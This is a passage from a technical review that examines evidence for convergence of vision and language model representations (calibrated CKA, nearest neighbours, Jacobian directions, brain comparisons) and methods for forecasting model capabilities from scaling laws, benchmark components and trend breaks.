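where P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two models use. With 1,024 inputs and 50 effective dimensions each, this is 0.05, but with 400 dimensions it is 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, however wide the models are.

Taking the highest similarity score across all pairs of layers also favors deeper models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

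Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They take the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances between them. The team therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than a global geometry.

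Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. The pair of layers with the highest real score needn't be the pair with the highest chance score, and τ follows the latter. If the widest layers grow faster than the real similarity does, the correction can be too severe for large models. The team measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, averaged over vision models:

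| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is thin because two of the families have only three sizes each, and no trend across three sizes can have a p-value below 1/6.

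They also found that the trend in both measures, even the local one, can depend on whether extreme activations are clipped before models are compared. Huh and colleagues had clipped them. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers another reading of the calibrated results by separating which inputs are related from how far apart they are. According to Shi and colleagues, the study found convergence in minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, which would make the shared structure partly global. But when Shi and colleagues checked, about 88% of the links shared by two models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the spanning-tree result mostly repeats the local one.

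### How fine is the agreement?

With only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and may not be very close. A photograph of a car might have other vehicles as neighbours because the collection has nothing more similar. With millions of images, its neighbours in a vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model may be captions about the same make of car.

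In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 images and captions as queries and searching for their neighbours in larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, with OpenLLaMA 3B, a language model. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Most of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove.

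The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, so the models agree on broad categories. Better language models also tended to be more similar to vision models, but this trend depended on the same coarse scale. With a million pairs, it disappeared when the score used ten neighbours and returned when it used 1% of the collection.

A larger collection makes agreement harder for any two models, so the drop should be compared with the scores for pairs of models with the same modality, which were still between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they increased a set of images from 256 to 16,384. The median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while pairs of vision models lost a little more than half of their agreement and pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed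 lost almost none. Shi and colleagues stress that a fixed number of neighbours tests a finer scale in a larger collection, so the fall doesn't contradict the original result. But it does show that the representation isn't fully shared, because a fully shared one would match at every scale.

Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the original trend continued in newer models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the earlier models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average similarity would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result, though the team did not test whether improving language and vision models together would help.

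Short captions could explain some of the disagreement between vision and language models. Researchers tested this by using Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51–58% when measured by the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances, which gives more weight to fine differences. Three directions of variation accounted for most of what the models had in common.

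The original test also gave each image exactly one caption. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per image or more images per caption, the scores fell. They regard this as a flaw in the measure, because two images with the same caption can displace neighbours that the models would otherwise share.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling the pairs shows whether two models are related at all, but not whether training made them alike, because networks with similar architectures may process inputs similarly even before training.

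In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. Similarity measured by mutual nearest neighbours was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). They conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture, and that training makes models' representations less similar.

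The result is a strong reason to be cautious about raw scores, but the two numbers don't separate the similarity due to training from the similarity due to architecture. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, so prompts that share many words may get similar activations in any such network. Training could replace that similarity with one that is smaller but more meaningful. The trained score also varies a lot within the paper. When Usama and Chang sorted the problems by difficulty, trained models scored 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones, both far above 0.612. These averages probably cover different layers, so the comparison with untrained models may depend on which layers a researcher chooses.

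In one study, the similarity between models' representations depended heavily on the layer. The study trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right, and divided each model at the layer where the classifier first did better than chance. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models may process a question similarly but produce their answers differently.

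### Do similar representations have similar effects?

Models can have similar activations but use them differently, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared how changes to activations affect outputs in 45 models.

Their method starts from the Jacobian J, a table of how much a small change in each activation at one layer changes each number in the final layer, averaged over many texts. Each word t has a list of output weights uₜ, which the model uses to score that word. Multiplying the two gives

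vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction in which a small change to a language model's activations most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did this for 23 models from five families, then compared the angles between the words' directions across families, using a version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) whose expected value is zero for unrelated models.

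In late layers the average CKA was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. In ten of the models, replacing the weights of all the intermediate layers with random ones but keeping the trained output weights gave 0.57, so training those layers accounts for a rise of 0.21. The rise doesn't contradict Usama and Chang, who compared activations instead of effects and used models that were untrained throughout. Agreement grew with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

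If two models have the same angles between their word directions, a rotation should turn one model's directions into the other's. The team fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. For each test word, they added the rotated direction to the second model's activations and recorded how the probabilities of other words changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those produced by the second model's own direction for the word. The best linear map, which can also stretch and skew, reached 0.78.

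Rotations also worked between modalities, though less well. The researchers used directions from language models to push image classifiers, which had not been trained on text, towards particular classes. The effect was towards the intended class for all 437 pairs of models, but only 23% as strong as with the classifier's own directions. Self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without labels, were an exception. DINOv2 and its successor agreed with language models less than a baseline with random layers did, although their activations resemble those of language models. Most of the tests by Koepke and colleagues used DINOv2, so the choice of vision model matters to both lines of research.

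### Why convergence might occur

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to explain why a model's activations for a sentence and its translation are most similar in its middle layers. They assume that sentences come from a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content shared across languages at the upper levels and language-specific vocabulary and surface grammar at the lower levels.

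To predict the next word in such a language, an ideal model first works up from the words to the abstract content, then back down to the next word. If each step takes a layer, the shared content is present mainly in the middle layers. Even there the similarity is incomplete, because the model must also keep details of the particular language to choose a word.

The team built artificial languages of this kind and trained small transformers on them. Similarity peaked in the middle layers, as predicted, and was higher for languages that shared more levels. It also appeared between two models that had each been trained on only one of the languages. A new prediction from the theory was that similarity should increase after subtracting from each layer whatever a linear formula can predict from the previous layer. The team confirmed this in existing language models.

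Doshi and colleagues distinguish this kind of similarity, in which inputs have the same neighbours, from alignment, in which a model also stores the same information along the same directions for both languages. In their experiments, alignment required enough training sentences that mixed the two languages. The theory explains how models could converge if their data share a hierarchy, but it can't tell us how much of a hierarchy photographs and captions share. The large-scale tests found coarse agreement between those two kinds of data.

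*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies JEPAs, models that learn to give matching representations to related observations. It proves that the representations of such models converge, up to a rotation, if the same states of the world count as related for each model. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training and observations that lose no information, though the paper acknowledges that real modalities do lose information. It also shows that the common method of training on corrupted copies of a single image makes a model represent details peculiar to images, which no rotation can match to text. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) argues that one of the paper's proofs is vacuous.

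### Comparisons with the brain

If all capable systems converge on similar representations, models and brains might resemble each other too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as a third view of the same reality, alongside images and text, and argues that whatever makes models more similar to each other should also make them more similar to the brain.

The largest survey, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the photographs and the language models processed their captions. The survey used CKA to measure the similarity between each model's layers and regions of the brain. This similarity had a correlation of 0.53 with the vision models' accuracy on ImageNet and 0.89 with the language models' average benchmark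 score.

The second figure comes from 36 models in a handful of families, and some of these models are derived from others in the sample, so the effective sample size is smaller than 36. CKA also tends to rise with width by chance, and the better language models are often wider. Gröger and colleagues point to earlier work in which the choice of similarity measure changed which models looked most like the brain.

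Shen and colleagues also followed two model families through training and found that similarity to the brain rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher performance. This order is weak evidence for that, since many things about a network change early in training.

The survey can't show whether architecture, data or objective produces the resemblance. Transformers were slightly more similar to the brain than convolutional networks with the same accuracy, but public transformers and convolutional networks often differ in training data as well.

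In 2024, Conwell and colleagues compared groups of models that differed in one factor at a time, drawn from a set of 224 vision models. Architecture and training objective made little difference to how well a model predicted brain activity. Training data had the largest and most consistent effect, and earlier work by Conwell, cited by Huh and colleagues, had also found that data plays a large role. But models with clearly different representations could predict brain activity about equally well. The researchers suspect that the usual methods of linking models to brains are too flexible. A high brain score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model represents images.

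### What each claim depends on

| Claim | Measure | Comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better language models are more like vision models in broad structure | Ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs | Shuffled captions | 12 language and 17 vision models | Holds, but levels off on reasoning tests in newer models |
| They also converge on a global geometry | CKA | Shuffled captions | The same models, then four families | Unsettled, and depends on how researchers choose layers |
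| Vision and language models agree on fine detail | Ten neighbours among millions of pairs | Pairs with the same modality | Mainly DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B | Fails |
| Training makes language models' activations more alike | CKA and five neighbours | Untrained models | 14 instruction-tuned models | Not supported |
| Training makes the effects of activations more alike | CKA between word directions | Random intermediate layers | 23 base models, 10 for the comparison | Holds |
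| Better models are more like the brain | CKA | Weaker models | 594 vision and 36 language models | A correlation with no clear cause |

The first claim has the most support, but the 204 pairs behind it are not independent observations. Each of the 12 language models appears in 17 pairs, and the 12 come from only three families. Shuffling the captions can show that a particular language model and vision model are related, but not that the trend would hold in a fourth family. For that question, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 204.

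## Predicting capabilities from the scores of many models

Benchmark scores, unlike activations, are available for closed models too. Tables of these scores can help forecast how well a stronger model will do on a harder task.

The usual tool for forecasting is a scaling law fitted to models trained for the purpose, such as the Gemstones models. To predict accuracy instead of loss, researchers often use an S-shaped curve, which keeps the predictions between 0 and 1:

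Y ≈ σ(β_f log C + α_f), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Y is accuracy and C is training compute. The numbers β and α have the subscript f because they apply to a single family, meaning one recipe used at several sizes. A curve fitted to Llama-2 can't be used for a family trained on better data.

Researchers fit an observational scaling law to existing models from many families. Models from two families can use the same amount of compute and get very different scores, so the method needs a measure of capability other than compute to compare them.

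### From a table of scores to a forecast

Ruan and colleagues built such a measure from their 77 base models. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together for about 97%. The first component is close to an overall average. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third gives most weight to programming.

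Three formulas connect compute to a harder task:

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

Y ≈ σ(β · S + α)

S is a model's list of three component scores. In the first formula, Bᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i, and γᵢ holds the weights that link that benchmark to the components. The dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the second, θ_f is how fast a family gains capability as its compute grows, and ν_f is its starting level. In the third, Y is accuracy on the harder task, and β and α are fitted to the data.

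Only the second formula depends on the model family, so researchers can fit the third to all the models at once, including models such as GPT-4 whose compute is secret.

In an invented example with one component, family A has S = 2 log₁₀ C − 44, family B has S = 2 log₁₀ C − 43, and accuracy on the harder task is σ(1.5 S − 3).

| Model | Compute | S | Accuracy on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
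| A, small | 10²² | 0 | 5% |
| B, small | 10²² | 1 | 18% |
| A, large | 10²³ | 2 | 50% |
| B, large | 10²³ | 3 | 82% |

The four models lie on one curve when plotted against S, but not when plotted against compute. Family B matches family A with about a third of the compute. Ruan and colleagues use this kind of comparison to express every model's capability as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it.

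The second formula has the least direct support. Within each family, the first component rose with the logarithm of compute in nearly a straight line, with an R² above 0.9, but most families have only a few sizes. Suppose a family has three sizes, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and its score rises by 1.5 and then by only 0.5. A straight line still fits with an R² of 0.92, and it predicts a rise of 1 for the next size, although growth is slowing.

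### How well the forecasts did

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weak models and predicting the performance of strong ones. They set the cutoff at the training compute of Llama-2 7B, 8.4 × 10²² operations, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing.

The first predictions were for four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported that ability appears suddenly at a certain scale, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. With many models, the apparent jumps were smooth but steep curves. If a study has only five models spread over a wide range of compute, one may fall below the steep part and the next above it, which looks like a jump. The component scores predicted the strong models' performance much better than training compute did.

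For tasks where a model acts as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal, the team held out the top tenth of models and predicted their results from the rest. The held-out models included GPT-4 and, on one of the two benchmarks, Claude 2. The predictions were accurate even though the best model used for fitting scored over 10% lower.

The method also predicted how much models benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This required a second curve, because the same base models do better on mathematics when they reason in writing, and more capable models gain more. The relation between component scores and performance on a harder task therefore depends on how people use the models, so an old curve can become wrong when normal practice changes.

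Splitting models by compute is an easier test than holding out whole families, because models from the same family can be in both the fitting and test sets. The team used Llama-2 7B for fitting, for example, and the 13B and 70B versions for testing. Predicting future models is a stricter test, so the team published its fitted curves in May 2024. In September it checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B, and reports that the predictions were accurate for these too.

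This is good evidence that the curves weren't just fitted to quirks of the original sample. But the third formula can make predictions only after someone has trained a new model and run the standard benchmarks on it, so the check doesn't show that anyone could have forecast these models' performance from their compute. Some of the targets were also easy to predict. For example, a very strong model will get nearly all simple arithmetic right, and any S-shaped curve that has levelled off will predict that. The check also ended just before models trained to reason at length became common.

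The team got about as good predictions from 12 of the 47 models as from all 47. They selected whole families of models that together covered the range of component scores well, because widely spread models determine the shape of a curve better than many similar ones. Needing fewer models also makes it much less work to apply the method to a new benchmark.

### How many abilities are there?

Psychologists have long used similar methods on people's test results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied one of them, factor analysis, to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the correlations between test scores. The team found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These factors explained 33%,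 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively, or about 82% in total before rounding.

Much of the apparent conflict with Ruan and colleagues, who found that a single component explained nearly 80% of the variance, comes from a difference in method. Principal component analysis makes the first component explain as much variance as possible. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors so that each task would belong mainly to one of them, which divides up whatever the tasks have in common. They also allowed the factors to correlate, and comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, which implies that a single principal component would have explained at least 57% of the variance in standardized scores.

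The choice of models matters too. Suppose a model's score on each of eight tasks is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated ability specific to that task. The correlation r between scores on any two tasks is then the general ability's share of the variance, and the first component explains (1 + 7r)/8 of the total.

| Sample | Spread of general ability | Spread of specific abilities | Correlation | First component |
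|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny to very large models | 15 points | 5 points | 0.9 | 91% |
| Models of about the same size | 5 points | 5 points | 0.5 | 56% |

The tasks are the same in both rows. General ability dominates the first sample only because those models differ so much in it.

Adding several similar tasks can create a factor. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of grammar or next-word prediction, which make up nearly all of the language-modelling factor. Ruan and colleagues had no such tests, so they couldn't have found that factor.

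Mixing base models with instruction-tuned ones, which have extra training in following requests, can also make abilities less correlated with each other. Among the 29 models, instruction tuning had a correlation of 0.44 with reasoning but −0.50 with language modelling. A sample of base models alone, like the main one used by Ruan and colleagues, doesn't have this source of variation.

The three factors therefore describe only these models on these tasks. Even that description is uncertain, because the analysis had to account for 351 correlations between tasks using only 29 models, 21 of them from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. One standard measure of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.9. A Bayesian version of the analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into much the same groups.

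Training length had almost no correlation with any factor. But every model whose training length is known was trained on 180 to 400 billion tokens, a range too narrow to show whether more training data helps.

### Fitting a curve to few models

A similar shortage of models limits forecasts of loss. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training records for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They fitted each law to the smaller models in a family and used it to predict the loss of the largest.

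The best laws typically had an error of about 4%, whereas assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of about 18%. An error of 4% is close to the best achievable, because models that differ only in their random seed can differ in loss by up to 3.5%. It is also small enough to be useful, since published training changes that were widely adopted had an effect of at least 4%.

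Checkpoints saved during training improved the predictions greatly. The usual formula, the one fitted to the Gemstones models, has five unknown numbers, so a family of four finished models is too small to determine them. Checkpoints add measurements of how the loss falls as one model receives more data. They are imperfect substitutes for finished models, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. But Choshen and colleagues found that checkpoints work well if researchers discard those from roughly the first 10% of training.

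If a training run goes badly by chance, all its checkpoints are affected, even if there are a hundred of them, and one such run can ruin a forecast for a small model family. All else being equal, larger models give better forecasts because they are closer in size to the model being predicted. Several small models can still be a better use of the same compute, because their random differences partly cancel out.

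Researchers can also borrow part of the formula from another family. Choshen and colleagues took from earlier work the two numbers that describe the effect of model size, and estimated the other three from models of a single size. For OLMo, they used checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. Longer extrapolations were less reliable. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the error was 15% when predicting from 30 billion parameters and 37% when predicting from 8.7 billion.

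When the team fitted each family separately, all five numbers often differed greatly between families. Borrowed numbers can therefore predict a family's losses well even when they are wrong for that family, because their errors can offset each other.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer with a fixed budget may care less about the average model than about what a well-made one could achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and over 2,000 models that they tested themselves. For each benchmark they drew a curve meant to have 98% of models below it at every level of compute:

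q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + bz)

Here z is the logarithm of the base model's training compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the distance from y₀ to the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. To fit the curve, the team penalised each point a model scored above it 49 times as heavily as each point a model scored below it. With these penalties, about 2% of models score above the best-fitting curve. Using the highest score instead would make the curve depend on a few outliers.

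The team sorted the leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and counted how many models from the next period were above it.

| Benchmark | Main subject | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56.3% | Small |
| GPQA | Difficult science | 42.4% | Small |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 70.0% | Small |
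| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Small |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some, early on |
| MATH, level 5 | Hard mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |

"Small" means that the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A fall to 96% would be within that range, but it would mean that twice as many models as intended were above the curve. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

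The last three periods were also only three months long, and the team compared models only at levels of compute that both periods covered. So the test shows how stable the boundary was over a few months, but not whether the curve can predict the capabilities of models trained with more compute than any before.

Base models fell far below the boundary in mathematics and instruction-following, the two subjects where the boundary moved. On MMLU-Pro, they were already close to it. This suggests that the boundary moved because developers got better at post-training, which z doesn't include. Training on questions like those in the test could have a similar effect.

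Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute. Their method would detect this once too many new models exceeded the curve, and they could then refit it. But forecasts already made from the old curve would be too low.

### When the trend changes

Patel and Han (2026) studied why newer models need less compute for the same capability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models with different combinations of published recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over that period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute used in 2019 for the same result. In the formulas of Ruan and colleagues, these gains would appear as a higher starting level ν for newer families.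 But the largest of these training runs used about 1/8,400 of the compute used for Llama-2 7B, so the gains for large models could be quite different.

A forecast can include gradual change like this, but sudden change is harder to allow for. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 predict the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is a form of the loss, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains.

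Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

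The exact ratio is uncertain. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide real progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger.

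Even so, extending the earlier line would have badly underestimated the fall in loss for the year after February 2026. The line gives a fall of 0.022, but at the new rate the loss will fall by 0.156.

A curve of loss against compute might have done better. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates, because the models could still lie on an old scaling law if OpenAI had begun to use much more compute. In a standard scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Without better data or methods, the logarithm of compute must therefore grow at least seven times as fast for the loss to fall seven times as fast. If OpenAI's training compute had been growing fourfold each year, it would have to start growing by a factor of at least 4⁷, or about 16,000, a year, which isn't plausible. If it had been growing by only 30%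 a year, the minimum would be a factor of 1.3⁷, or about 6.

Curves that predict capability from pretraining loss can miss gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A curve fitted to earlier models would have predicted almost no difference between the two. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this stage doesn't affect pretraining loss.

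In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Techkoll reports that two indexes that combine many benchmarks, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no change in trend to match the sudden change in loss. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. A model can get better at this, and so score higher on benchmarks, with little change in its loss.

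### Why good predictions don't reveal causes

The formulas that Ruan and colleagues use to predict how well models act as agents give a lot of weight to HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The paper describes programming ability as "driving agent performance", which may well be true. But HumanEval could predict agent scores just as well if developers who train on a lot of code also do other things that make good agents. The regression also estimates only three slopes, one for each component, and the weights of all the individual benchmarks follow from those, so these weights aren't separate estimates. Training a model on problems like those in HumanEval would raise its predicted agent score, whether or not it became a better agent.

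Trend breaks are just as hard to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared trend lines by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. But over the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer, and models that reason in writing, so the lines can't show which change mattered. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't been using reinforcement learning for tasks like these.

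The line through the best models at each date can also bend because a different developer has taken the lead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that ran from 2024 into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the acceleration in late 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar amount, about a year later. If reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speed-ups, the same advance reached the two companies at different times, and there is less reason to credit the second speed-up to AI systems helping with research.

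The faster fall in OpenAI's loss also has competing explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. In that case, progress should slow again once the company has caught up. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fast decline could continue. Both explanations fit the same 13 models, so the fitted line is not evidence for one over the other.

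It would help to know how much compute was used to train each model and to have data from other developers. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve, and Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as one would expect if OpenAI had some catching up to do.

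## Separating architecture from data, date and developer

Developers tend to change architecture, data, training settings and compute together, so it is hard to tell from existing models how much the architecture contributes to a benchmark score. A causal diagram, in which an arrow means one factor affects another, makes the problem clearer. The release date has arrows to architecture, data and compute, because someone training a model in 2024 can use methods, data sets and chips that didn't exist in 2021. The developer has arrows to the same three factors, because companies differ in habits, budgets and private data. Architecture, data and compute each have an arrow to the score.

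Architecture is therefore linked to score in two ways. The direct arrow is the effect researchers want to measure. The other paths run from architecture back to the release date or the developer, then forward through data or compute to the score, which makes the release date and the developer confounders.

To separate the effect of architecture from that of data, researchers can compare models trained on the same data or include a good description of the data in a regression. Comparing models from the same year works less well, because two companies can use very different data in the same year. Holding everything else fixed is not always right, either. If a more efficient architecture lets developers train on more tokens for the same money, a regression that holds the number of tokens fixed will miss that part of the architecture's benefit.

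Even a complete description of the data may not be enough to separate the effects of two factors that nearly always change together. In a regression with two predictors whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. If the correlation between a new architecture and better data is 0.95, this factor is about 10, so 92 models would separate the two effects only about as precisely as 9 models in which architecture and data were uncorrelated.

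### What the rest of the recipe adds to size

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to measure these effects with 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024. All are dense transformers with public parameter and token counts, and they range from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers recorded architectural features, such as the number of layers and the type of normalization. They also recorded the number of training tokens and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data.

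Many developers don't publish their data mix, so the team also estimated it from the models' own writing. It gave each model only the start-of-text marker, sampled 5,000 to 10,000 continuations, and used another language model to sort them by type. Where the true mix was available, the estimated share of web text correlated with the actual share at 0.92. Stylistic features, such as sentence length, matched the training data less well.

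The team then trained predictors made of decision trees for each benchmark. One kind of predictor used only the numbers of parameters and tokens. The other kind started with these two and added whichever features reduced the error most. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Benchmark | Always guessing the median | Parameters and tokens | With added features |
|---|---|---|---|
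| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, five examples given) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The added features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28% compared with parameters and tokens alone, with the largest reduction on LAMBADA. On MMLU, scale accounted for most of the predictive power and the other features added little.

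Part of the gain may come from recognising model families, because models from the same family can be in both the training and test sets. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁸, don't rule this out. Liu and colleagues got them by repeating the comparison with 50 random seeds on the same 92 models. This shows that the gain doesn't depend on the seed, but it doesn't show that the gain would appear in other models.

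The share of code stood out among the data features. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25% code tended to do better at programming but worse on LAMBADA and several common-sense tests. The team suggests 15 to 25% code as a compromise, though the best share depends on how much a developer values programming.

To test this, the team trained models with 460 million parameters and changed only the data mix. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25% worked well for language and programming together. These runs are much better evidence of cause and effect than the survey. However, each one stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of its planned learning-rate schedule, and the best mix for a large, fully trained model could be different.

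The survey also found that models whose writing resembles web pages do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the runs, accuracy did fall as the share of web text rose, but a loss-based measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%.

### Correcting for publication bias

Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can correct for architectural variants that developers never released. They did try to correct for another publication bias, in which noisy estimates attract attention because they happen to be large.

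For each benchmark, they compared models that have a certain architectural feature with models that don't, adjusting for parameters and tokens. They then fitted a line to the results:

estimated effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

If imprecise estimates tend to be larger, b₁ is positive. The corrected effect is b₀, the line's value when the standard error is zero. Suppose three benchmarks give effects of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The average effect is 0.04, but the corrected effect is 0.01. The full method, PET-PEESE, also has a version that uses the squared standard error.

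| Feature | What it does | Corrected effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Represents word order by rotating parts of the activations | +0.015 |
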